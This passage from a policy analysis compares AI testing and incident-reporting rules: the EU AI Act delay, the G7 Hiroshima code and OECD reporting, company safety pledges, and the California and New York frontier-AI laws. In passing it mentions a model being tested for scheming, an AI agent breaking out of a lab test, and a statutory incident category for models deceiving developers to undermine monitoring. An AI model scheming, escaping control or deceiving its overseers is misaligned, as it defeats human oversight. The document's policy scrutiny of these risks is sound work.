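It is unclear when the last row takes effect. The omnibus delayed the chapter with the high-risk requirements, but Articles 72 and 73 are in a different chapter, so artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives August 2, 2026, as the date incident reporting began. However, the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk are in the delayed chapter, and without them it is hard to identify anyone who must report. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* does not include reports on high-risk systems among the rules that authorities began to enforce in August 2026. The most natural reading is that providers do not have to report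 under Article 73 until their systems legally count as high-risk, from December 2027 at the earliest, though a court could disagree.

Article 73 required the European Commission to issue guidance by August 2, 2025, which might have cleared this up. The Commission published a draft and a reporting form that September and took comments until November 7. The law firm Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from August 2, 2026, but there was still no sign of one in early December.

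According to Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance*, the draft guidance's examples of incidents and malfunctions include misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy and downtime. A provider therefore couldn't avoid reporting an incident by arguing that its software had run normally and merely given a wrong answer. The draft does not cover general-purpose models with systemic risk (European Commission, 2025).

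The guidance on monitoring will also be late. The Commission was supposed to prescribe a template for the monitoring plan. Under the omnibus, it must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by September 2, 2027.

### The arguments over the delay

The European Commission's main argument was that companies could not yet know what the law required. A requirement for "appropriate" accuracy means little without methods and numbers, which the EU's standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, were supposed to supply by August 2025, but they missed the deadline. The Commission argued that standards, although voluntary, help companies understand what to do and authorities know what to check. Without them, two regulators could reach opposite conclusions about the same X-ray software, and a small developer would struggle to afford legal advice.

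Many countries were also late in setting up their authorities, which the European Union cites in the omnibus as another reason. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) notes that enforcement can begin in practice only once these authorities exist. Providers also need the authorities in place before they can send them incident reports.

The postponement is arguably unfair, because the Commission and the member states caused much of the delay, while the people exposed to untested systems bear the risk. In a joint opinion in January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities urged legislators to consider keeping the original dates for some duties.

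The argument about standards is also much stronger for testing than for incident reporting, because a developer may need a standard to measure robustness but not to recognize that someone has died. Early reports could have helped the standards bodies by showing which failures happen in practice. The EU could have started incident reporting in countries whose authorities were ready and postponed the rest.

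A more serious problem is that the delay lets some systems escape the Act for good. High-risk systems that are already on the market when the rules start are exempt unless their design changes significantly. The European Union explains in the omnibus that one unit is enough. If a developer sells a single copy of its X-ray software in July 2028, it can go on selling the same version for years without meeting the new requirements. (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030.)

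This exemption gives developers a reason to release products early and then avoid changing them. If the X-ray developer later discovers the problem with older scanners, and the repair counts as a significant change, it would have to bring the whole system into line with the Act. It might add a warning to the manual instead. The exemption predates the omnibus, and some rule of this kind is reasonable, since few people would want every existing system withdrawn at once. But each month of delay adds more systems to the exempt group.

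### What the law left out

The clearest loss is the coverage of near misses. The Commission's 2021 proposal defined a serious incident as one that "leads, might have led or might lead" to the listed harms. The final text keeps only "leads", so near misses no longer count, as Sidhu and colleagues note. Article 73 does not require a report if grid software is about to cut off a hospital and an operator stops it in time. California's newer definition does cover some events that harm nobody.

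Concern about overwhelming the authorities with reports would be a sensible reason for the change, but the EU's medical device law avoids that problem by covering near misses only when the harm could have been serious. Under that law, a manufacturer may have to report that its device missed a tumour even if a radiologist caught it in time.

As a partial substitute, the Act requires an organisation that has reason to think a high-risk system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights to stop using it and inform the provider and the authority, even if no harm has occurred. The grid operator would therefore have to inform them if the near miss revealed a continuing danger. However, this duty is in the postponed chapter and has no deadline in days.

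The Act also mostly excludes failures during development. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the law exempts research, testing and development before release. Tests in real-world conditions are not exempt, and providers must report serious incidents during them. The exemption may or may not cover an AI agent that breaks out of a laboratory test and interferes with real systems, as in the cases that the UK AI Security Institute recorded.

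The AI Act's protection for people who raise concerns is firmer but narrower than what the 2019 guidelines proposed. Article 87 extends the EU's whistle-blower law to breaches of the Act, so an engineer who reports that her employer skipped the required tests has legal protection against dismissal. The guidelines also called for protecting NGOs, trade unions and anyone else with a legitimate concern, whether or not a company had broken a rule. A patients' group can complain to the authority under the Act, but if the developer then threatens to sue, the group must rely on other laws for protection.

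## The G7 Hiroshima code of conduct and its reporting framework

On October 30, 2023, while the EU was still negotiating its AI Act, G7 leaders endorsed two voluntary texts on advanced AI, both named after Hiroshima, where they had begun the work that May. One is a set of eleven Guiding Principles, which National Law Review's *G7 Leaders Agree on Guiding Principles and Code of Conduct* (2023) describes as help for organisations that develop, deploy or use advanced AI. The other, the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, covers the same topics in eleven "actions" and gives developers more detail on each. Since 2025 the OECD has invited companies to explain publicly how they carry out these actions.

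The Code is meant as a stopgap for companies to follow "while governments develop more enduring and/or detailed governance and regulatory approaches". Five of its actions deal directly with testing and failure.

| Action | Central wording | Main qualifiers | What the company decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Testing | "diverse internal and independent external testing measures" | "appropriate measures"; attention to listed risks "as appropriate" | Which tests to run, for which risks, and who counts as independent |
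| 2. Monitoring after release | "Identify and mitigate vulnerabilities, and, where appropriate, incidents and patterns of misuse" | "where appropriate"; "encouraged to consider" | Which incidents to deal with, and whether to keep records of them |
| 3. Public reports | "meaningful information for all new significant releases" | "significant"; most contents are examples | Which releases count, and how much to publish |
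| 4. Sharing and reporting | "Work towards responsible information sharing and reporting of incidents" | "Work towards"; "as appropriate" | What to share, with whom and when |
| 6. Security | "Invest in and implement robust security controls" | "may include"; "appropriate to the relevant circumstances" | How strong the protection is |

The other six cover risk management policies, labels for AI-generated content, safety research, global problems such as climate change, technical standards, and the protection of data and intellectual property. All eleven carry one more qualifier, that organisations should act "in a manner that is commensurate to the risks".

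### Testing and monitoring

The Code goes further on external testing than the OECD's principles, which don't mention it, or UNESCO's Recommendation, which calls only for external review. It says developers should test in secure environments at several points, particularly before release. But it doesn't define "independent", so a developer could hire an outside firm, keep control of its findings and still claim to have followed action 1.

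The Code also lists seven kinds of risk for testers to consider:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- help with cyberattacks;
- danger to health and safety, including through control of physical systems;
- models that copy themselves or train other models;
- harm to individuals and communities, such as discrimination;
- threats to democratic values and human rights, such as disinformation;
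- chain reactions that could affect a whole city or field of activity.

OECD Watch later complained that the OECD's guidance for companies had no adequate list of harms. The Code's list shows that governments can agree on one. Its weakness is the phrase "as appropriate", which would let a developer that never tested whether its model could copy itself say it had judged the test unnecessary. The Code also sets no threshold for passing a test. It says only that systems should not pose "unreasonable risks", a standard that the OECD's principles also use without defining it.

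In action 2, the first "where appropriate" applies to incidents and misuse but not to vulnerabilities. Read literally, a company should always look for vulnerabilities but may choose which actual failures to deal with, which is an odd order of priorities. One useful effect is that a near miss counts if it exposes a vulnerability. If a chatbot gives a user working instructions for sabotaging a power station, and the user reports this instead of acting on it, the developer should fix the vulnerability even though nobody was harmed.

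Action 2 uses the word "appropriate" five times. Companies are only "encouraged" to document reported incidents and to consider rewarding outsiders who find flaws. But without records, a company can hardly notice patterns of misuse, which the same action calls for it to look for.

### Publishing, sharing and security

Action 3 is probably the firmest of the five. It says developers should publish a transparency report for every significant new release and keep it up to date. The suggested contents include details of safety evaluations and the results of red-teaming. Users can learn from the report what a developer knew when it released the model, but not what went wrong afterwards.

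The heading of action 4 is the only place where the Code mentions reporting incidents to others. The text below it lists what companies should share: evaluation reports, security and safety risks, dangerous capabilities, and attempts to get around safeguards. The list is not exhaustive, but it omits incidents. The phrase "work towards" in the heading weakens the action further, because a company that joins a committee to discuss a future reporting scheme is arguably working towards one.

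The G7 Code names other developers, governments, civil society, academics and the public as recipients of reports. The Montréal Declaration left out other developers, who may be the most useful recipients because a trick that defeats one company's safeguards often works on another's. But the Code omits the people harmed, whom the Declaration included. It also adds that reporting "should safeguard intellectual property rights", which a company could cite to avoid explaining how its model failed.

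Action 6 of the Code covers security, which matters because a thief who has a model's weights can remove its safeguards and run it indefinitely, and nobody can recall it. The action's main sentence has no "where appropriate", and the action includes a commitment to have a process for managing vulnerabilities. Its standard for guarding against disloyal staff is weaker than it looks. Protection should be "consistent with protections provided for their most valuable intellectual property", so a company that protects all its secrets poorly can protect its models just as poorly. Action 6 includes no commitment to disclose a theft.

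Some of these qualifiers are sensible, because the Code is open to universities and small firms as well as the largest developers, and a rule that suited all of them without any room for judgement would have to be very weak. But the Code does not make anyone responsible for deciding whether a company judged well each time it relies on "as appropriate".

### A questionnaire about practices

The G7 promised in the Code to develop "monitoring tools and mechanisms". In 2024 it turned to the OECD (G7, *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process*, 2024), which tested a questionnaire with companies that summer. The reporting framework opened on February 7, 2025. Its first version had 39 questions in seven sections, and the OECD estimated that answering them would take three to four hours, which isn't long for a company to describe how it manages all the risks of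 its AI.

These are the questions closest to testing and incidents, from the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*:

| Number | Question | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 1c | "Describe how your organization conducts testing (e.g., red-teaming)" | Whether a model is fit to leave development |
| 1d | "Does your organization use incident reports, including reports shared by other organizations", to identify risks? | Learning from failures; yes or no only |
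| 1f | "Is external independent expertise leveraged", and if so, how? | Outside assessment of risks |
| 4d | "Are steps taken to address reported incidents documented and maintained internally?" | Record-keeping |
| 4f | "Does your organization share and report incident-related information publicly?" | Disclosure |

The framework's questions on testing and incidents are about what a company usually does. They don't cover how many incidents it had last year, what happened in any of them, or what its tests found. A developer with fifty serious failures could therefore truthfully give the same answers as a developer with none. The OECD's separate incident form, by contrast, describes a single event.

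Question 1d is especially weak because a company that once read another company's account of a failure could answer "yes" and leave the section's final comments field blank.

The rules for the first version, which the OECD still had online in 2026, required companies to answer every question, attest that their answers were accurate and report again within 12 months. OECD staff checked that the company was based in an eligible country, that no answer was missing and that the links worked, but they did not check the substance of the answers. The OECD could remove a company from its list of participants if the company's conduct did not match its report, but somebody else would have to discover the mismatch. It is unclear whether the OECD has ever used this power.

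Eligibility is limited to countries that belong to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or that adhere to the OECD's AI principles. This appears to exclude Chinese developers, which make the best open-weight models.

### What the first reports contained

In September 2025 the OECD published *How are AI developers managing risks?*, an analysis based on 20 reports. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI took part, along with Japanese firms such as NTT and Fujitsu, several small consultancies and a Korean preparatory school. Meta and xAI did not take part.

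The most detailed account of the answers on external testing is *広島AIプロセス「報告枠組み」参加に向けた手引き* (2026), a guide from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications for Japanese companies that want to take part. It draws on the OECD's analysis and on the reports themselves. Many organisations said they valued outside researchers and experts, and they described commissioning tests or comparing external results with their own. Some used no outside bodies. Most answered "yes" to question 1d.

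Incident sharing depended largely on who an organisation's customers were. Several organisations said they published updates in blog posts or transparency reports. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, had agreed to exchange information about threats and vulnerabilities. Companies that sell to other businesses tended to inform customers individually. Few organisations reported sharing the results of their risk evaluations with civil society groups.

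The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*, a summary of the analysis, finds "a greater willingness to share lessons from failures". This may be true, but the reports can't establish it, because there was no earlier round to compare them with and the finding must rest on what companies said about themselves.

According to the OECD's *Shaping trustworthy AI*, larger companies often concentrated on risks to society as a whole, such as large-scale misuse, while smaller ones concentrated on the concerns of their own sector. The OECD also judged that large technology firms had more advanced ways of evaluating risk. This is plausible, since they build the most capable models and can afford specialist teams, but the difference may partly reflect better-written reports.

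In a later study, *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) reviewed 24 reports, 18 of them from organisations with at least 250 employees, and surveyed 110 people who work on AI. The reports ran from nine to 60 pages. Many small developers gave detailed answers on testing, where they had technical strengths, but wrote little about governance, and some included advertising. Some foundation model developers were vague about how their policies worked in practice, and others mostly supplied links. Bogen and colleagues conclude that companies under intense public scrutiny may "paradoxically provide less granular information" although they are able to provide more.

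They also found few numbers. Organisations described red-teaming programmes but rarely gave error rates or other results, so a reader might not learn whether a company's red team had ever stopped a release. Most organisations also didn't distinguish their current practices from planned ones.

### Two answers to the same question

Anthropic and OpenAI both published reports on April 15, 2025, but their answers to question 1c, on testing before release, differ greatly. Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) answers in one sentence, which directs the reader to a section of the Transparency Hub on the company's website. OpenAI's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, which contains the company's 2025 answers, names the US and UK AI safety institutes and two independent organisations, METR and Apollo, as outside testers. Apollo had tested OpenAI's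 o1 model for scheming (covertly pursuing aims of its own), and METR had tested how well the model worked autonomously and did AI research, according to the report. OpenAI publishes such findings "where possible and relevant".

OpenAI's answer is better, mainly because others can check it. METR and Apollo could publicly object if they had not done the tests, and readers can look up the findings in the document OpenAI links to. Anthropic may still have tested just as thoroughly and described the work elsewhere.

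Describing it elsewhere has a drawback, though, because web pages change. Of Anthropic's 39 answers, 36 refer the reader to its Transparency Hub. By July 2026 the linked page, *Voluntary Commitments*, described a framework for complying with California's SB 53, which became law five months after Anthropic filed its report. Someone who follows the link from the 2025 report today will find the company's current practices rather than its practices at the time of filing. Bogen and colleagues warned about this problem and recommended that companies put the information in the report itself, even if they have to copy and paste it.

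Anthropic answered "yes" to question 1d, on incidents. For question 4f, on informing others, it again pointed to the hub and mentioned the Frontier Model Forum's agreement, which covers "threats, vulnerabilities, and capability advances". Such an agreement helps other developers but does not inform the public.

### Version 2.0

The OECD launched a revised framework on May 28, 2026, after a pilot with organisations from seven countries. According to the OECD (2026), the new version separates model developers, application developers and deployers, so each can focus on the questions relevant to its role, and it takes account of AI agents. The seven sections remain, but companies now choose from set answers as well as writing their own.

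Set answers make comparison much easier. If every developer must choose from the same list of testing methods, a buyer can see at once who leaves out external testing. But set answers also make it easier to tick a box without doing much, and a ticked box for "external red-teaming" gives less information than OpenAI's old answer, which named its testers. Such names will have to come from the written parts.

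Participation has grown, though less than the launch suggested. Some 57 organisations had pledged to report under the new version, but at the end of November the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* listed new reports from only about 20 of them. Amazon and Mistral AI were among those without one. Other organisations, including Anthropic, had reported without pledging. In total, 35 reports had been published since the beginning of October, compared with 25 in the whole of 2025. Ten of these 35 came from France, which held the G7 presidency in 2026 and had produced none the year before, so government encouragement seems to matter a good deal when reporting is voluntary.

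The OECD planned to use the reports it received by September 1 for its next review. There was no sign of that review in early December, so it is too early to tell whether the new form has produced better answers about testing or incidents.

The revision did not add any verification. In its current disclaimer, the OECD says more bluntly than the old rules did that it "does not review, screen, verify, or redact" companies' submissions before publishing them. The first version's rules required companies to update their reports every year, but companies are now "invited" to do so.

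### Can public answers create pressure without checks?

The argument for the framework is that publicly answering common questions changes companies' behaviour even if nobody audits the answers. When the OECD published its analysis, Jerry Sheehan, its director for science and technology, argued that voluntary reporting provides "common reference points" and spreads good practice, including to smaller firms. Several participants told the OECD that preparing a report had clarified who was responsible for what and improved communication between their technical, legal and executive teams, which is some evidence that companies learn from reporting. An engineer who has to answer question 4d may discover that the company keeps no record of how it handles incidents, which is useful to know even if nobody reads the report.

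Outside pressure is harder to demonstrate. It requires readers to compare the answers and act on them, for example by buying from a different company. In Bogen and colleagues' survey of people who work on AI, about half knew of the framework but not its details, and a hospital's purchasing department is unlikely to know more.

The OECD's summary reports that participating companies also "strongly object to the idea of ranking reports", because rankings could penalise honesty and deter others from taking part. The concern about honesty is reasonable, since a developer that admits to three failures would probably rank below one that writes two pages about its commitment to safety. But without rankings, it is difficult to see how comparison would put pressure on anyone. A ranking could avoid penalising honesty by scoring how specific the answers are, so that admitting a failure and explaining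 the repair would count in a company's favour.

Another risk is that companies' answers will become more alike while their practices do not. The Japanese guide explains the purpose of each question and lists elements that a reply might include. This helps small firms that have never written such a report, but it also lets a company write a respectable answer about red-teaming just by following the guide. A reader can't tell that answer from one based on experience.

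Having the OECD fully audit every report would be expensive and would probably drive away many of the small organisations that version 2.0 is meant to attract. Bogen and colleagues propose a cheaper option, in which companies would state which parts of a report an outsider had audited, who did it, when, and what they found. The OECD could add this to the form without verifying anything itself, since the named auditor could contradict a false claim. They also suggest that governments and large buyers count a good report in a company's favour when awarding contracts or funding, which would encourage companies to answer well and buyers to read the answers.

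## Safety pledges by AI companies and the US state laws that followed

In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration, and nine more companies joined them over the next year. Companies made further pledges at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 and in a declaration signed in Paris in November 2026. In the meantime, two US states turned parts of the earlier pledges into law. California's SB 53 has applied since January 1, 2026, and New York's RAISE Act will apply from January 1, 2027.

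The pledges focus on safety and severe risks and hardly mention ethics. OpenAI's writing has the same emphasis. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) found some form of the word "ethics" in only 16 of 424 articles on the company's website, while "safe" and "safety" appeared 687 times in 2024 alone. This emphasis affects what companies test for, because a pledge about severe risks directs testers towards weapons and cyberattacks and has little bearing on other failures, such as software that misses tumours.

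| Subject | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Paris, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testers | "External red-teaming" | Consider outside evaluations "as appropriate" | Support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" |
| Stopping | No promise | No development or release if risks stay above the company's own thresholds | Mechanisms to shut a model down, but no thresholds |
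| Publication | A report on every significant release | A safety framework, and how the company carries it out | Capabilities, limitations and known risks |
| Incidents | No promise | No promise | Signatories "recognize the value" of sharing information on serious ones |

### The White House commitments

In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), companies promised internal and external red-teaming for all major releases, with particular attention to biological, chemical and radiological weapons, cyberattacks, control of physical systems, models that copy themselves, and bias. They also promised to publish a report on each significant release, including the results of tests used to judge whether the model was fit for use. The document calls for "independent domain experts" but doesn't give them control over their findings.

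The companies promised to reward outsiders who find weaknesses and to "work toward" sharing information about risks and attempts to get around safeguards, but they did not commit to reporting incidents. The G7's Hiroshima code, which followed three months later, repeats much of this wording.

White House commitments that mentioned particular models applied only to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", so a company slightly behind its rivals could argue that its new model was exempt. When eight more companies signed in September 2023, the White House changed the comparison to each company's own best model.

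The Biden administration described the companies' commitments as a first step towards binding rules, and the companies intended to keep them until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force. The Trump administration later rescinded Biden's executive order on AI but did not undo the commitments.

### Seoul: a promise to stop

Sixteen organisations, including xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu, made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul. According to the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each would publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France. The framework would set thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable and explain what the organisation would do if a model reached them. Each organisation also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risk below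 its thresholds.

That is the strongest promise in any of the three pledges. But the company sets the thresholds, judges whether a model has crossed them and decides whether its safeguards are good enough. Governments and other "trusted actors" should have a say in the thresholds, though for home governments this is only "as appropriate". Companies must also explain how outsiders take part in assessing risk, "if at all", so a company can comply by saying that it involves none.

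Under the Seoul text, companies may withhold commercially sensitive information only if revealing it would do harm out of proportion to the benefit to society. This exemption is stricter than the one in the OECD's guidance for companies. The Seoul text does not mention incidents.

The number of signatories later rose to 20, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) collected every public framework and found them from only twelve developers. At least eight signatories had therefore not published a framework by September 2026, about a year and a half after the deadline.

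### Paris: outside testing "where appropriate"

President Macron of France hosted the meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on November 9, 2026. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six governments and ten companies and said the declaration was open to more. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine governments and nine companies. It added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom and did not include the Japanese company Sakana AI. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI were on both lists. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026) reported that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

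Developers agreed to support evaluation by qualified independent testers "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". Under the second condition, a company that has never used outside testers could cite that as its existing practice.

In another, much firmer passage, all signatories commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, under those authorities' oversight and with independent evaluation. The effect of this commitment depends on whether an authority has such standards, and the survey by Schwab and colleagues suggests that few outside the EU do.

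*Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September 2026, leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI. The Paris text mentions a "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", apparently the same one, among the efforts it builds on, but it does not make testing mandatory. Softer wording may have been needed to get companies to sign.

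The Paris Call is the only one of the three pledges that deals with incidents. Signatories "recognize the value" of agreeing on how to classify incidents and of sharing timely information about "serious cyber and AI control incidents". They would also share "precursor signals of serious harm", which covers near misses. The information could pass between companies, between governments, or between the two. The Paris Call does not include affected people or the public among the recipients, set a deadline, or define "serious". Signatories have yet to explore whether a mechanism for cooperation would help.

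Other parts are more concrete. Developers will build mechanisms to shut down models within their control, even during training and internal use. Signatories agree to publish non-sensitive test findings in a standard format, which could make companies much easier to compare. Governments will offer whistleblowers confidential channels.

The Paris Call contains nothing like the Seoul thresholds, though companies that signed in Seoul are still committed to those. The French safety group CeSIA told Stanciuc that the declaration lacked teeth. That criticism seems fair on testing, because a signatory could probably comply without changing anything it does.

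### Did companies keep their promises to the White House?

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies that made the 2023 commitments. They divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each taken word for word from the text. A company got a point for an indicator if its own public documents showed it had met it. Two researchers separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 75.6% of them and settled the rest by discussion with the whole team.

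The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple, which had signed only five months before the evidence cut-off at the end of 2024, came last with 13%.

Companies did best on labelling AI-generated audio and images, with an average of 92%. Many of them earned full marks simply because they make no such models, but the eight that do still averaged 84%. The lowest average was 17%, for protecting model weights, where 11 companies scored zero. (The study's results section gives 22.9%, but with 11 zeros and no score above 66.7%, the average can't exceed 20.8%.)

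The results on testing and disclosure were mixed:

- Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had red-teamed for every risk on the White House's list.
- Only the same two had arrangements for sharing non-public information with the government.
- All 16 had joined a forum for sharing information, because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. Wang and colleagues could not tell whether members actually shared information about risks there.
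- Half scored zero on rewarding outsiders who report flaws. This is surprising, since a reward works only if outsiders know about it.

A low score doesn't prove that a company broke its commitments, because only one of them was to publish reports, and a company may have good reasons not to disclose how it protects its model weights. Some scores may also be too high, because companies got credit for a useful step even if their other actions undermined it. The study also can't show that the pledge changed any company's behaviour, since a company might have done the same work without it.

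Wang and colleagues put much of the blame on the design of the commitments. The White House set up no way to monitor them, and some, such as "advancing privacy", are too vague to tell what would count as keeping them. The researchers recommend that future pledges specify what evidence is enough to show compliance and require companies to report publicly, perhaps after six months.

At an earlier summit, at Bletchley Park in England, four leading developers made a more specific promise to give the UK's AI safety institute access to models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) cites a Politico report that three of the four had yet to do so by late April 2024, about six months later.

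### Google and the timing of a safety report

The White House commitments set no deadline for the report on a new model, and a dispute over this arose in 2025. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25 without a model card, the document in which developers usually summarise a model's tests and limitations. Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on Gemini, told TechCrunch that the release was "experimental". She said Google had already tested the model for safety and would publish a card when the model became generally available. Google published a short card in mid-April.

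That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google told TIME that it was honouring its public commitments and that outside testers, including the UK AI Security Institute, had checked Gemini 2.5.

Google's label is a weak excuse, because the companies had promised reports on "all new significant model public releases", and a model that the public can use is a public release. But Google did publish something within about three weeks, and neither the White House text nor the Seoul text sets a deadline. The critics could still fairly complain that users had gone without the information for those weeks.

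### How Anthropic withdrew a pledge

From 2023, Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, included a commitment to pause training or delay a release if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. The commitment was meant to hold regardless of what other developers did. Anthropic dropped it in version 3.0 of the policy, in February 2026.

The company argued that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. This argument is serious and could be right about the consequences, but every developer in a close race can use it. A promise to stop matters only when a developer has a lot to lose by stopping, and it has the most to lose when competitors are close behind.

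In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", and The Next Web reported that the organisers cited the dropped commitment. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues more generally that when one laboratory weakens its standards, others have a market incentive to follow, and that there is no forum where laboratories must justify their safety decisions.

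Anthropic had also signed the Seoul commitments, which allow companies to change their approach if they publicly explain why, as Anthropic did. But signatories also promised not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they cannot keep below their thresholds. It is debatable whether a company can give up unilateral pauses and still keep that promise, and there is no forum with the authority to decide.

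Anthropic's revision also changed much more than the pause. Zhu compared successive versions of developers' frameworks, commitment by commitment, and checked whether a reader could learn what had changed from each company's own account of the revision. Version 3.0 contained 86 material changes, and Anthropic's account did not clearly identify 58 of them. One of those 58 removed a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Anthropic had published a marked-up copy showing every edit for most of its other revisions, but not for this one, its largest.

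Other companies revise their frameworks in similar ways. Across all the revisions that came with an explanation, companies did not clearly identify 64% of the material changes, or 30% on a more lenient count that credits them for mentioning the general type of commitment that changed. About three-quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened or removed them, and companies were less likely to identify these changes than improvements. OpenAI, for example, had promised to "continue to enable external research and government access". The next version kept only an optional clause on outside evaluation, and OpenAI's twelve-item list of changes did not include this one.

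The exact percentages are uncertain because language models did much of the coding in this study and no person besides Zhu coded the changes independently. The percentages depend especially on the line between a clear explanation and a partial one. But two other models that coded a sample also rated most changes as unclear and most as weakening a commitment. Zhu doesn't infer that companies were hiding anything, since the people who write these accounts may be more eager to describe what is new.

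### California's SB 53

California's governor vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and then asked a group of experts what to do instead. They recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, and SB 53 was an attempt to put these recommendations into law, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature*.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the threshold at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Most of the duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those with revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year.

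A large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company sets risk thresholds, uses outside assessors, protects model weights and responds to critical safety incidents. Much of this is also in the Seoul commitments, but the law doesn't set a minimum standard for any of it. A company could meet the requirement to describe its use of outside assessors by writing that it seldom uses them.

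The duty to comply is the most important change, because a company that ignores its own framework now breaks the law. The company also may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance, except for statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time.

By the time they release a new model, large developers must produce a report summarising their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and the part that outside evaluators played. The White House commitments set no such deadline. A dispute like the one over Gemini is still possible, because giving a model to others mainly to evaluate it does not count as a release, and a company might try to describe an "experimental" public version that way.

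*Critical safety incidents.* All frontier developers, large or not, must report four kinds of event to California's Office of Emergency Services:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
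- a model deceives its developer to undermine controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of a few specific things, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

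Only the last kind of event can be reportable without anyone being harmed, and the developer judges whether the risk has materially increased. If a thief copies a model's weights but hasn't yet hurt anyone, California doesn't require a report, while the EU's Code of Practice gives its signatories five days to report the theft. This is a strange gap in a law about catastrophic risk, because the theft should be dealt with before anyone uses the model.

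Developers have 15 days from discovering an incident to report it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report needs only the date, a short description, the reason the event qualifies as an incident and whether it involved internal use of the model. It doesn't have to show how the developer had tested the model, and updates are optional.

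Members of the public can report incidents too. The office must review developers' reports but only "may" review the public's.

Frontier developers may not punish or silence certain employees for reporting a breach of the law, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Employees can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority or someone in the company with the power to act. This whistleblower protection covers people whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who notices a problem may not be protected. It doesn't cover disclosure to journalists. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

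California's public records law does not cover incident reports, employees' reports, or the summaries of internal risk that large developers send to the state, normally every three months. Companies may also redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must explain the redactions as far as those concerns allow and keep the full text for five years. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must produce an anonymized summary of incidents each year. A developer whose model has the same flaw as one involved in an incident might learn of it from this summary, but up to a year late and without knowing which other model was involved.

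Only the Attorney General can seek penalties, and the maximum is $1 million per violation. That is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for even the smallest of the large developers.

### New York's RAISE Act

The first version of New York's RAISE Act was much tougher. It would have banned the release of any frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to BillTrack50. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, days after President Trump issued an executive order against state AI regulation, according to National Law Review. She approved it on the condition that it be amended, and signed the amendments in March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026)).

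The final RAISE Act is close to California's law. The two require identical frameworks and reports on new models, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Sidhu and colleagues note that New York also adopted California's definition of a critical safety incident, so the stolen weights would go unreported there too.

| Subject | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
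| Usual deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has reason to believe, that an incident occurred |
| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

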